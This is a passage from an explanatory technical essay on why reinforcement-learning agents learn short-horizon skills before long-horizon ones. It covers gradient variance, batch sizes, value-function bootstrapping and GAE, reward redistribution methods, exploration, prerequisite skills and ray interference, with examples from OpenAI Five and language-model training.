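
### One final reward or many along the way

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which the agent takes H actions and receives one reward between 0 and 1 for the whole attempt. Language models often train on such tasks. The simplest gradient estimate multiplies that reward by the sum of ∇ log π over all H actions.

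The variance of this estimate is at most C·H, where C is an upper limit on the average squared size of ∇ log π at any step. The terms for different steps are uncorrelated, so their average squared sizes add, and the reward can't magnify them because it never exceeds 1. The proof assumes a fixed policy and a C that does not depend on H.

When rewards accumulate at every step, the standard bound on the variance grows as H³. The total reward can be proportional to H, which contributes a factor of H², and adding up the noise from H actions contributes another factor of H. For a single decision, the bound grows only as H², which matches Baxter and Bartlett's result.

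Neither bound gives the number of samples needed, because that also depends on the signal. Wei and colleagues define the noise scale as the variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For this estimate, it is the number of attempts that must be averaged for the total noise in the average to equal the signal. To show that the noise scale grows no faster than H, they have to assume that the true gradient's length stays above some fixed value however long the task becomes. In their simulated control tasks, the gradient's squared length grew with H.

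The assumption could fail in a long game with a single reward for winning. Suppose H decisions matter equally, and each shifts the chance of winning by an amount proportional to 1/H. The squared length of the gradient then falls as 1/H, and the bound on the noise scale grows as H². A single bounded reward limits the noise, but it can also leave each decision with very little signal.

### Larger batches as a remedy

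The most direct remedy for noise is to average more attempts before each update. Wei and colleagues estimate how well the direction of an update matches the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

expected match ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of attempts in the batch, ν is the noise scale and c is the match that an infinite batch would give. The match improves with the square root of B when B is much smaller than ν, but more attempts add little when B is well above ν. B and ν affect the match only through the ratio ν/B, so a task with twice the noise scale needs a batch twice as large.

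They tested this by comparing a method that uses a critic with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares several attempts from the same starting point. A critic reduces noise but can introduce bias, so GRPO should catch up when batches are large. One task was Pendulum, in which the agent swings a simulated pendulum upright. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a reward only at the end. They ran three versions of the critic method, which relied on the critic to different degrees.

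With 5 actions, GRPO was ahead even with the smallest batch of four attempts. With 25 actions, it needed a batch of between 256 and about 1,000 attempts to get ahead. With 200 actions, it needed about 65,000, and even then it beat only the version that relied most on its critic and tied with the other two.

Results were less regular on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With 200 actions, GRPO never caught up with two of the versions, but it was no longer behind the third at batch sizes of 256 and above. These comparisons don't isolate variance, because the critic method also performs differently on longer tasks. However, Wei and colleagues measured higher noise scales at longer horizons in the control tasks.

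A larger batch reduces every skill's variance by the same factor, but it helps some skills learn more than others. In the coin-flip game with γ = 0.9, the fast choice is clear after four samples, so increasing the batch from 1,000 games to 200,000 hardly helps. The same increase raises the slow choice's signal-to-noise ratio from near zero to 1.

Increasing the batch size may help distinguish noise from a short-sighted objective. If noise is holding back long-range skills, larger batches should let the agent learn them after fewer updates, narrowing the gap with short-range skills. They won't help if the nearby gold gives a higher discounted return. Larger batches can take a lot of compute, though, because an agent that needs 50,000 times as many samples for one skill has to play all those games.

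### An experiment with the delay taken out

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much a long horizon slows learning in a task with no delayed rewards. The agent sees a handwritten digit at each step, names it and immediately receives 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The next digit is random, so the answer has no effect on what follows.

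Hilton and colleagues then made the algorithm look for delayed effects anyway. They set it to credit each reward to all previous actions, with weights that depended on γ, and chose γ from an artificial horizon h:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

They varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992. (For large h, this measure is about twice the usual horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.) Every later reward that enters an answer's return is pure noise, and the variance of that noise follows from the discount weights:

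γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = ¼(h + 1/h − 2)

The result is in units of the variance of one reward. At γ = 0.9, where h is 19, it is about 4.3, the same as the noise on the fast choice in the coin-flip game. At h = 256 it is about 63. The gradient's total variance is a fixed part, due to the digit task itself, plus a part proportional to this noise. For all but the smallest h, the total variance is therefore an affine function of h (a constant plus a multiple of h).

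A larger batch can cancel the extra variance exactly, but this takes proportionally more samples. Hilton and colleagues therefore predicted that the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy would also be affine in h. They trained networks ranging from 1/64 to 8 times a standard size and counted the steps until each reached 99% accuracy on the training digits.

The counts followed the prediction closely overall, but the fit was poorer at short horizons and for larger models. At very short horizons, the number of samples fell as h increased. The paper suggests that the training settings may be responsible, perhaps the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates.

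The fixed part matters a great deal. Hilton and colleagues also fitted equations for the amount of training that makes the best use of computing power for a model of a given size. In these equations, raising h from 1 to 256 multiplies that amount by only about 2 to 5, depending on the model's size. The researchers caution against relying on the precise fitted values, especially at long horizons, where the larger models had not trained for long enough. They also say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

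The derivation assumes that steps are independent, which is untrue of Dota 2 and of most tasks where planning matters. It also removes any need to explore. More importantly for the order in which skills are learned, naming a digit is a short-horizon skill at every value of h. The experiment therefore confirms half of the noise explanation, that a short horizon makes near effects easier to learn. The task has no distant effects, so the experiment did not test whether they are harder to learn.

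### Does the effective horizon grow during training?

Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon that determines how much training an agent needs depends on how long rewards take to follow the actions it is currently learning. This delay may increase during training, as the agent moves on to skills that take longer to be rewarded. On this view, γ sets only an upper limit on the horizon. An agent whose γ gives a horizon of several minutes could begin with skills that are rewarded within seconds, and learn them with close to the amount of training that a short horizon would require.

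Their formula for the digit task doesn't predict this. In that formula the noise depends only on γ, so an agent learning a fast skill still gets noise from the whole horizon. The conjecture holds only if something else, perhaps a good value function, removes the noise from later events. The conjecture also assumes that agents learn skills with tight feedback first, so it isn't evidence that they do.

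Hilton and colleagues proposed this explanation partly to account for a large difference between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1 before it made the best use of its computing power. A longer horizon plausibly explains part of this difference. But the factor of 2 to 5 in the digit experiment is far smaller than 2,000, and Dota 2 differs from naming digits in many other ways.

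Batch sizes provide some indirect evidence. Hilton and colleagues searched for a good batch size schedule on StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, and found that the best batch size grew during training, roughly as the 0.84 power of the number of steps so far. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that longer training runs also benefit from larger batches. By their fitted laws, when computing power increases 100 times, the best batch size becomes about 6 times as large on StarPilot and about 3 times as large on Craftax, a survival game.

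Both findings are what one would expect if agents move on to skills whose effects are harder to detect. But the average gradient also tends to shrink as an agent runs out of easy improvements, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio even if every reward is immediate. Zheng and colleagues varied the computing power, model size, batch size and learning rate in these experiments, but not the horizon, so their results don't test the affine law. Wei and colleagues measured higher noise scales in longer tasks, which is the direction the law predicts, but three horizons are too few to establish a straight line.

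Zheng and colleagues also found that the best model size on Craftax did not grow steadily with computing power, so such laws may not extend from one task to another. They connect this result with ray interference, in which learning one part of a task holds back the others, and argue that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment. A more direct test of the conjecture would keep γ fixed and measure the noise scale for near and distant choices separately throughout training.

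## The value-function explanation: distant credit must first be predicted

A value function can remove much of the noise that later events add to a return. The algorithm can add up rewards for only a few steps and use the value function's prediction for the rest of the game. But a distant reward then reaches an earlier action only through that prediction. Until the value function has learned that well-placed teams tend to take towers, the decision that placed the team well gets no credit for the tower.

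### Bootstrapping and its generalised form

Bootstrapping means using the value function's own later prediction in place of rewards not yet seen. The simplest version looks one step ahead. The agent is in a situation s, acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Temporal-difference learning moves V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′). The error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), also estimates the action's advantage.

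Suppose V(s) is 2.4 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If a hero makes a last hit for a reward of 0.4 and the critic's estimate for the next state is 2.3, δ is +0.3. If the hero leaves the creeps instead, it receives no reward at that step, so δ is positive only if the critic's estimate for the new state is already above 2.4.

The algorithm can also wait k steps, add up the k real rewards, and use the critic to estimate the rest. A larger k reduces reliance on the critic but adds noise. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced and OpenAI Five used, takes a weighted average of the estimates for every k. The k-step estimate gets a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1.

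This average has a simpler form. A k-step estimate equals the sum of the first k prediction errors, each discounted by γ per step, because every prediction in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The error l steps after the action appears in all estimates longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The advantage is therefore

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + (γλ)³δ₃ + …

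With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus the critic's first prediction.

### A window of 2.7 seconds

Berner and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which gives a window of 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play. (The paper prints this as 1/λ = 20, but the formula should be 1/(1 − λ).) Discounting shortens the window only slightly, to 19.2 steps with a 60-second horizon and 19.9 steps with an 840-second horizon.

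The difference between the two weights is enormous. At the 840-second horizon:

| Delay | Weight of a reward in the discounted return | Weight of a prediction error in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| 10 seconds | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1 minute | 0.93 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 minutes | 0.70 | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

A tower that falls five minutes after a decision can still reinforce that decision, but only if the critic's prediction changes within the first few seconds. Suppose a hero sets off to join teammates, and the critic raises its prediction from 2.4 to 2.6 because grouped teams tend to take towers. That rise enters the decision's advantage with nearly full weight. When the tower falls, the critic has already predicted most of the reward, so little prediction error remains to credit to any action.

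If the critic's value estimate doesn't rise when the heroes group, the whole prediction error appears when the tower loses health or falls, and the credit goes to whatever the heroes did in the last few seconds. γ determines which rewards the critic should predict, while λ determines how soon after an action the prediction has to change for the action to get credit.

The machines that played OpenAI Five's games sent them for training in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. At each cut, the critic's prediction replaces the rest of the game, so later rewards still count to the extent that the critic predicts them. Only actions in the last 20 or so steps of a segment lose much of their window of observed rewards, and Berner and colleagues report relatively little loss from this.

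The other limit affects how the network learns to use its memory. OpenAI Five's network carried information from step to step, but training traced errors back through at most 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. This makes it harder for the network to learn to remember something that will matter only later, which could hurt the critic when an important fact is no longer visible. The limit doesn't restrict which rewards count, because the advantage is a single number calculated from predictions that can include rewards many minutes away.

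### How credit spreads backwards

A small example shows why this favours short-horizon skills early in training. A plan takes five steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last step. There is no discounting, the reward is certain, and all predictions start at 0. Each time the agent carries out the plan, the algorithm moves every prediction halfway towards its one-step target.

On the first pass, only the prediction one step before the reward changes, to 0.5. Every earlier step leads to a situation whose prediction was still 0. On the second pass, the position two steps away rises to half of 0.5, and so on:

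| Passes | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Suppose the agent can choose at the start between beginning the plan and taking 0.4 immediately. The immediate reward gets full credit on the first try. The plan is credited only with the predicted value of the position five steps away, which is 0.36 after eight passes and 0.50 after nine. Until the ninth pass, training pushes the agent towards the smaller reward.

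Those pushes also slow down the critic, because an agent that prefers the 0.4 rarely starts the plan. If it starts the plan in one game out of 20, nine passes take about 180 games. This example has no discounting or noise, so bootstrapping alone causes the agent to learn the near skill first.

The number of passes grows in proportion to the length of this plan, at about two per step. It can grow much faster if the algorithm averages all its past targets equally. Each extra step of delay then multiplies the number of passes by about 2.7, because the early zeros stay in the average. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) argue in *RUDDER* that the number of updates also grows exponentially with the delay when the agent follows random sequences of situations, even with a fixed learning rate.

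Large systems update their predictions for many earlier steps at once. With λ at 0.95, a prediction error can affect about 20 earlier steps. A neural network also changes its predictions for similar situations together, including situations much earlier in the game.

OpenAI Five gives some evidence of how much generalisation helps. Berner and colleagues trained an extra output to predict the winner, much as they trained value functions. Only the last segment of a game contains the result, so for every earlier segment they used the network's own prediction at the end of that segment as the target. A 20,000-step game has about 78 segments, so without generalisation the result would take about 78 rounds of training to reach the opening.

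Yet one agent, trained to about version 56,000, could by version 5,000 already roughly predict which situations lead to a win, although it still played badly. Rough long-range prediction therefore took less than a tenth of that training run to develop.

This weakens the value-function explanation, but perhaps less than it seems to. Berner and colleagues compare the early predictions to those of inexperienced spectators, who can tell which team is ahead from simple signs. Telling whether one hero's move across the map has helped is much harder. A critic that can predict the end of the game can therefore still favour short-horizon skills. For example, if it first learns that a lead in gold predicts a win, its predictions give more credit to last hits, which earn gold.

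### Methods that shorten the wait

Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as a way to turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. They list ways to help deep reinforcement learning do this, including memory, planning and reasoning about actions the agent didn't take. Other methods learn from finished episodes, which avoids having to spread credit back one step at a time.

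RUDDER redistributes the reward within an episode. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to predict the total return from the episode so far. Each step then receives the change in this prediction as its reward. If the predicted return rises from 20 to 70 when the agent picks up a key, that step receives a reward of 50. A correction at the end makes the redistributed rewards add up to the original return, so the best policies stay the same.

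If the network predicted perfectly, no action would change the expected reward at any later step. The agent could then learn an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested their method, RUDDER, on a task where the agent must choose between immediate and delayed reward. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end, while any other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and do not affect the reward. RUDDER learned the better opening exponentially faster than the methods it was compared with, which included bootstrapping with λ = 0.9 and several forms of reward shaping.

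RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. Adding RUDDER led to faster learning on average in 32 games and higher final scores in 29, but a split of 29 to 23 could easily be chance. The gains were larger in four games the researchers selected for delayed rewards, including Bowling. They also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that very long sequences cause it problems, and that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

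Later work has tried other ways to divide a return. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one method gives every step an equal share, while others fit rewards for single steps or random subsets of steps so that the rewards add up to the observed total. Equal shares require no prediction, but the agent must then average across episodes to learn which steps mattered.

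Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and look back. Their method learns the probability h that the agent took a certain action, given the situation it later reached. It compares h with π, the policy's ordinary probability of that action, and multiplies each later reward by

h/π − 1

Suppose heroes leave the creeps in 10% of comparable situations, but in 15% of those that led to a fallen tower. The ratio h/π for leaving is then 1.5, so a tower reward of 2.25 adds about 1.1 to the estimated advantage of leaving and subtracts about 0.13 from that of staying, before discounting. The algorithm can update both estimates regardless of which action the hero chose. If the action doesn't affect whether the tower falls, the ratio is 1, and the reward and its noise drop out of the estimate.

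Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a task where an initial choice determines the final reward, but the situations in between all look the same. An ordinary critic can't learn the value of the choice by bootstrapping from those situations, because its estimate of their value averages over both outcomes. Learning from full returns solved the problem but worked less well when the intermediate rewards were noisy. The version of their method that conditions on later situations was the most robust to this noise. A second version, which conditions on the return, did no better than the baseline.

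Bootstrapping fails permanently here, since more games only make the average more accurate. Something similar could happen in Dota 2, where a team can't see most of what its opponents are doing. However, the task was tiny, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment* contains only small diagnostic problems. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still called the method largely theoretical.

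Hung and colleagues introduced temporal value transport in 2018. When the agent recalls an earlier moment from memory, an attention mechanism lets the algorithm carry value directly back to that moment, skipping the irrelevant steps in between. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the method has worked on challenging problems but that its estimates are biased. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the transported value acts as a fictitious reward, which may change which policy is best.

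Each of the three methods must first learn something (a prediction of the return, a hindsight probability or which memories matter), but it can then connect a choice to its result at any distance in one update. The discounting explanation would still apply if the designers kept γ below 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, although they set γ to 1 in their experiments, as did Arjona-Medina and colleagues.

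### Critics for language-model agents

Many developers of language models have stopped using critics. Wei and colleagues trace this to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, and to complaints that critics take up memory and predict poorly. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so near and distant causes of success get equal credit from the start of training, as do actions that had no effect.

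GRPO trains agents without a critic, which makes it useful for testing the value-function explanation. If these agents still acquire short-horizon skills first, something other than value-function learning must be the cause.

To test whether a critic helps on long tasks, Wei and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to work in a computer terminal. Each attempt could last up to 64 turns, and hidden tests determined a single reward at the end. With batches of 128 and 512 attempts, PPO with a critic beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048 attempts, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

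The critic also reduced computation at small scale. One version of PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 attempts while using about a quarter of the estimated processor time. But at 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less estimated processor time.

These critics had advantages that OpenAI Five's lacked. Wei and colleagues trained them for 250 updates before the agent began to learn, and gave them access to the grading tests and the target state, which the agent could not see. They also trained the critics on the full outcome of each attempt, so predictions for the first action could improve before later predictions did.

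They also raised λ for longer attempts, setting it to 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the number of actions in an attempt and α is a constant. With α = 0.5, the real outcome still has a weight of about 0.14 for the first action of a long attempt. With OpenAI Five's fixed λ of 0.95, that weight is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ over a 20,000-step game.

The experiment therefore shows that a prepared critic can help an agent learn from long attempts when data are scarce. It doesn't show how long an untrained critic would slow the agent's learning, and Wei and colleagues did not track which skills the agents learned first.

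Bootstrapping may not be the main source of the benefit either. In the simulated control tasks, a version of PPO with λ = 1, which used its critic only as a baseline, scored almost exactly the same as the version that bootstrapped least. So the critic may have helped mostly by reducing noise, as any good baseline does.

### Doesn't a good critic remove the handicap?

In principle, a value function can credit an action long before its consequences arrive. If the critic is exact, the prediction errors after δ₀, the error for the action itself, average zero because the critic's estimates already account for what the policy tends to do next. The average of the GAE sum is therefore the average of δ₀, which is the true advantage, for any λ. A decision that adds 0.2 to the team's expected discounted return gets an average credit of 0.2 at the next step, even if the tower falls five minutes later.

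Berner and colleagues have evidence that OpenAI Five's critic became good enough for long-range learning. When they continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it improved at horizons up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They concluded that the training could assign credit accurately over such periods. But they began with a skilled agent because they expected long-horizon planning in such agents and not in ones trained from scratch. Their result is therefore about what is possible late in training, after the period that the value-function explanation covers.

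A critic must also relearn its predictions as the agent's policy changes, and it may not keep up. In Wei and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments, the gradient estimates that relied most on the critic matched the true gradient's direction less and less closely as training went on. They measured this in only one run for each version of PPO, but the result is a reason not to assume that more training always improves the critic.

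Even an exact critic may give an early strategic decision little credit, because V(s) is the expected return under the agent's current policy. Suppose a good map position lets a team fight for a tower worth 2.25. If the team wins that fight one time in five, the position is worth 0.45 before discounting, barely more than a last hit. If the team learns to win four times in five, the same position is worth 1.8. Both values are correct for the policy at the time, so better credit assignment would not have made the agent learn the strategy any sooner.

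## Explanations that do not depend on delay

A team that loses most of its fights gains little from good positioning, and would gain just as little if the tower's reward arrived immediately. Agents could also learn strategic skills late because they rarely practise them or discover them by chance. These skills would then share long delays, but the delays would not be why agents learn them late.

### Rare choices get less practice

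Suppose a hero has 100 chances at a last hit in each game but only one decision about whether to leave the creeps and attack a tower. If the effect of either choice takes 150 samples to detect, as in the coin-flip game without discounting, the hero collects enough samples of last hits in a game and a half but needs 150 games to collect enough of the tower decision.

Rare choices also have less total reward at stake. If a player gets 100 last hits per game (an invented figure), they bring in 40 points, while one outer tower brings in 2.25, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Frequency could therefore favour last hits almost as strongly as a 60-second horizon does (26 to 1), even if every reward arrived immediately.

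OpenAI Five had a separate output for teleport targets because of this kind of imbalance. Another output chose targets for attacks and most spells from up to 189 units. Berner and colleagues found that a single output became very good at aiming combat spells, but they expected it to learn little about teleports, which are rarer. The designers also gave the network a separate output for placing observer wards, which reveal part of the map, because heroes rarely place them.

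The difficulty may have been that rare choices shared parameters with common ones, rather than that examples were scarce. OpenAI Five's largest batches held about 150 games' worth of steps, so a decision that each of the five heroes faces once a game would appear more than 700 times. But when rare and common choices share parameters, the common ones dominate the average gradient, and a larger batch doesn't change their share. A separate output removes this competition from the last layer of the network, although the layers below are still shared. Berner and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without the separate output, so their paper doesn't show how much it helped.

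Unlike the delay explanations, the frequency explanation predicts that an agent should learn a common choice faster than a rare one, even if the reward comes minutes later for the common choice and within a second for the rare one.

### Sequences that chance seldom finds

Before an algorithm can reinforce a plan, the agent has to carry it out at least once. If the plan takes n particular actions in a row, and the untrained agent chooses each with probability p, the agent completes the plan by chance in a fraction pⁿ of its attempts. If p is 10%, that is one attempt in 1,000 for three actions and one in a million for six.

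In the exploration explanation, a skill's difficulty depends on how many actions have to be right, regardless of how long they take. OpenAI Five could perform ten actions in 1.3 seconds, but if it had a 10% chance of choosing each one correctly, it would get all ten right only once in 10 billion attempts. It would need just one lucky choice to find a single decision that is rewarded five minutes later. The delay explanations predict that the agent would learn the ten-action combination first, since its reward comes so soon, while the exploration explanation predicts that it would learn the single decision first.

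According to Berner and colleagues, training also makes an agent less likely to begin a long sequence at all if any slip in it leaves the agent worse off than usual. This happened with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster at a fixed place on the map. Early in training, the heroes had no chance against it. By the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it.

The designers therefore set Roshan's health in each training game at random, anywhere between zero and its normal value. Suppose a weak team can do only a tenth of the damage a normal fight requires. If all health values are equally likely, the team can still win in about one game in ten, and it learns that the fight can be worthwhile.

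Roshan helps compare the explanations because its reward comes quickly. The monster drops an item called the Aegis, and picking it up earned every hero 5 points, as much as winning the game. An agent that avoids Roshan therefore misses a large reward at the end of a single fight, which a short horizon would explain poorly. However, the paper doesn't test the randomised health on its own.

Other attempts to broaden exploration had mixed results. OpenAI's first one-against-one agent, in March 2017, beat scripted opponents but got confused against humans. It began to beat them after the designers randomised properties such as the units' health and speed during training. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the designers increased the randomisation and he started to lose. Neither change affected when rewards arrived, though these reports are informal.

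The five-hero agents had learned to move as one group along a single lane (one of the three paths between the bases), which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the gold in the other lanes. To discourage this, the designers also assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalised it for leaving them. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without these assignments, they found little benefit. A designer's reason for adding an exploration aid is therefore weak evidence that the agent needed it.

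Language models offer clearer cases of failed exploration. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. They trained it with GRPO, so if every attempt at a problem failed, every advantage was zero and the problem contributed nothing to the update. After long training, the model began to earn reward on only about 6% of these problems. Rewarding it for more varied word choices didn't raise this share and made training unstable.

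Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution worked better. After Qu and colleagues trained it on problems with and without these openings, it could solve more of the problems unaided. Like lowering Roshan's health, the openings let the agent earn some reward before it could manage the whole task. Discounting and critics can't explain the original failure, because GRPO uses neither.

### Plans that need skills the agent lacks

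A plan's measured payoff depends on how well the agent can carry it out. Let e be a team's execution skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q the quality of its plans on the same scale. The simplest assumption is that the payoff is their product:

payoff = e · q

If both start at 0.05, the payoff is their product, 0.0025. Raising q to 1 while the team still fights badly increases the payoff only to 0.05, a gain of 0.0475. With perfect execution, the same improvement in q would add 0.95.

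But the product alone doesn't explain why execution should come first. It treats e and q alike, so good fighting is just as useless without a plan as a plan is without good fighting. Execution has an advantage only if it also earns something by itself, as last hits and kills do in Dota 2. Suppose that the total return is

R = e + 2eq

A small improvement in execution now raises the return at a rate of 1 + 2q, and a small improvement in planning raises it at a rate of 2e. With q still at 0.05, the rates are:

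| Execution skill e | Return from better execution | Return from better planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

At the start, improving execution raises reward 11 times as much as improving planning by the same amount. Once execution, e, exceeds 0.55, improving planning raises reward more, although neither the delay nor the horizon has changed. Planning also becomes easier to learn. As e rises from 0.05 to 1, the effect of a better plan grows 20-fold, so detecting it takes 1/400 as many samples if the noise stays the same.

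An agent's strategy can depend heavily on a single skill, as OpenAI found with buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. A script originally decided when to use it. When the designers gave the agent control, it was worse than the script at first, and it adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback. Its overall skill dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent control buyback in a small share of games and gradually raising that share. They also mention cases in which an agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never learned the parts of the game that depend on using it well.

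The designers also arranged training so that individual skills came first. They started with low team spirit partly to give each hero a clear reward for learning to fight on its own. In small runs that covered only early training, they measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results, on which a randomly acting agent scores 0. Agents with no team spirit reached the lower ratings fastest, but agents with a team spirit of 0.5 reached 150 and 175 faster. This fits both the prerequisite explanation and the noise explanation, since less reward sharing also means less noise.

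Dependence between skills can also favour learning strategy first. Five heroes who attack a lone enemy together will usually win even if they use their spells badly, so grouping up could be worth learning before fighting well. The prerequisite explanation predicts late learning only for plans that fail without good execution. It also predicts that an agent given a ready-made script for fighting would learn such plans much sooner, even if the rewards and their timing stayed the same.

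### Learning one skill at a time

When skills share a network, an update that improves one can make another worse. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) studies how this affects an agent that learns from its own choices, using a task with no delay. The agent sees one of two signals and picks one of two actions. Each signal has its own correct action, which earns 1 point immediately.

Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the agent picks correctly after each signal. The policy has a separate parameter for each signal and one shared parameter that makes action 1 more likely after both. Learning to choose action 1 after signal 1 therefore also makes the agent choose it after signal 2, where it is wrong. With very small updates and no sampling noise, J₂ changes at the rate

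2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is what the agent learns from signal 2 itself. The second is the harm from learning about signal 1. The equation for J₁ is the same with the two signals swapped.

If the agent is right 50% of the time after signal 1 and 5% after signal 2, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.11 while J₂ falls at about 0.007. Training makes the weaker skill worse until the stronger one is nearly complete. The weaker skill then recovers slowly, because the agent rarely picks the correct action and so rarely receives a reward to learn from. With no interference left, J₂ rises only 1/28 as fast at 5% accuracy as it would at 50%. The overall score stays almost flat in the meantime, which Schaul and colleagues call a plateau.

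Ray interference occurs only when learning one skill harms another and the agent learns only from what it already does. Schaul and colleagues found that any one of three changes eliminated the problem. Giving each signal its own network removes the harm between skills. Having the agent act at random while it learns, or having a teacher supply the right answer every time, keeps low performance from slowing learning.

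Another experiment used eight signals and eight actions. Most runs learned roughly three of the correct responses together, then added the rest one at a time, with a plateau before each. The plateaus became exponentially longer.

Ray interference predicts that whichever skill has a head start will be learned first and slow the learning of the others, so it doesn't on its own predict that short-horizon skills come first. The head start could come from discounting as well as from frequency, exploration or prerequisites. Combined with any of these, ray interference would make a small difference between skills look like a sharp division into stages.

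It is uncertain how often this happens in large systems. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it may explain plateaus on Atari games, where an agent has to learn several skills that interfere with each other, but they point out that many complex tasks show no plateaus. They recommend tracking each skill separately and then checking whether an apparent plateau disappears when each skill has its own network.

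Qu and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model trained on one hard problem together with one easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model solved it quickly but took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. A related easy problem with a similar success rate did much less harm. They write in the text that it helped slightly, but in a figure caption that it still slowed learning. With 256 easy and 256 hard problems, adding the easy ones sped up early progress on the hard ones but led to a lower final level.

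Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems solved on a single attempt rose steadily, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell and was below the original model's after about 300 updates. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, which reinforces solutions that were already likely and makes correct solutions to other problems less likely.

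A strong correlation between interference and the loss of solvable problems supports this. But the measure of interference is the fall in the probability of correct solutions, so the two quantities partly measure the same thing. The experiments also compare easy problems with hard ones rather than near payoffs with distant ones. They show that an agent can favour what it already does well when every reward comes at the end of the answer.

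### Stronger signals first

Deep networks may learn in stages even without reinforcement learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but can represent only linear relations between input and output. The task breaks down into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength, s, that measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to correct outputs.

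In a network with two layers of weights, if a is the part of a mode that the network has learned so far, a grows at a rate proportional to

a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the time a mode takes to develop is roughly proportional to 1/s. A mode 18 times as strong as another would therefore develop in about one-eighteenth of the time. The network's error hardly changes after the stronger mode has developed and before the weaker one does.

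The equation resembles the one for ray interference, but Schaul and colleagues warn against treating the two processes as the same. In a linear network, a low score doesn't reduce the amount of useful data, and it isn't clear that learning one mode undoes progress on another. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved this kind of stage-by-stage learning for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but not for the entire training process of deeper networks.

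If the theory does carry over to agents, it supports both explanations that depend on delay and explanations that don't. A skill can have the strongest signal because it comes up often, because its reward is large, or because discounting has weakened the signals of competing skills. In all three cases, an agent that learns from the strongest signal first would learn that skill first.

### Varying only the delay

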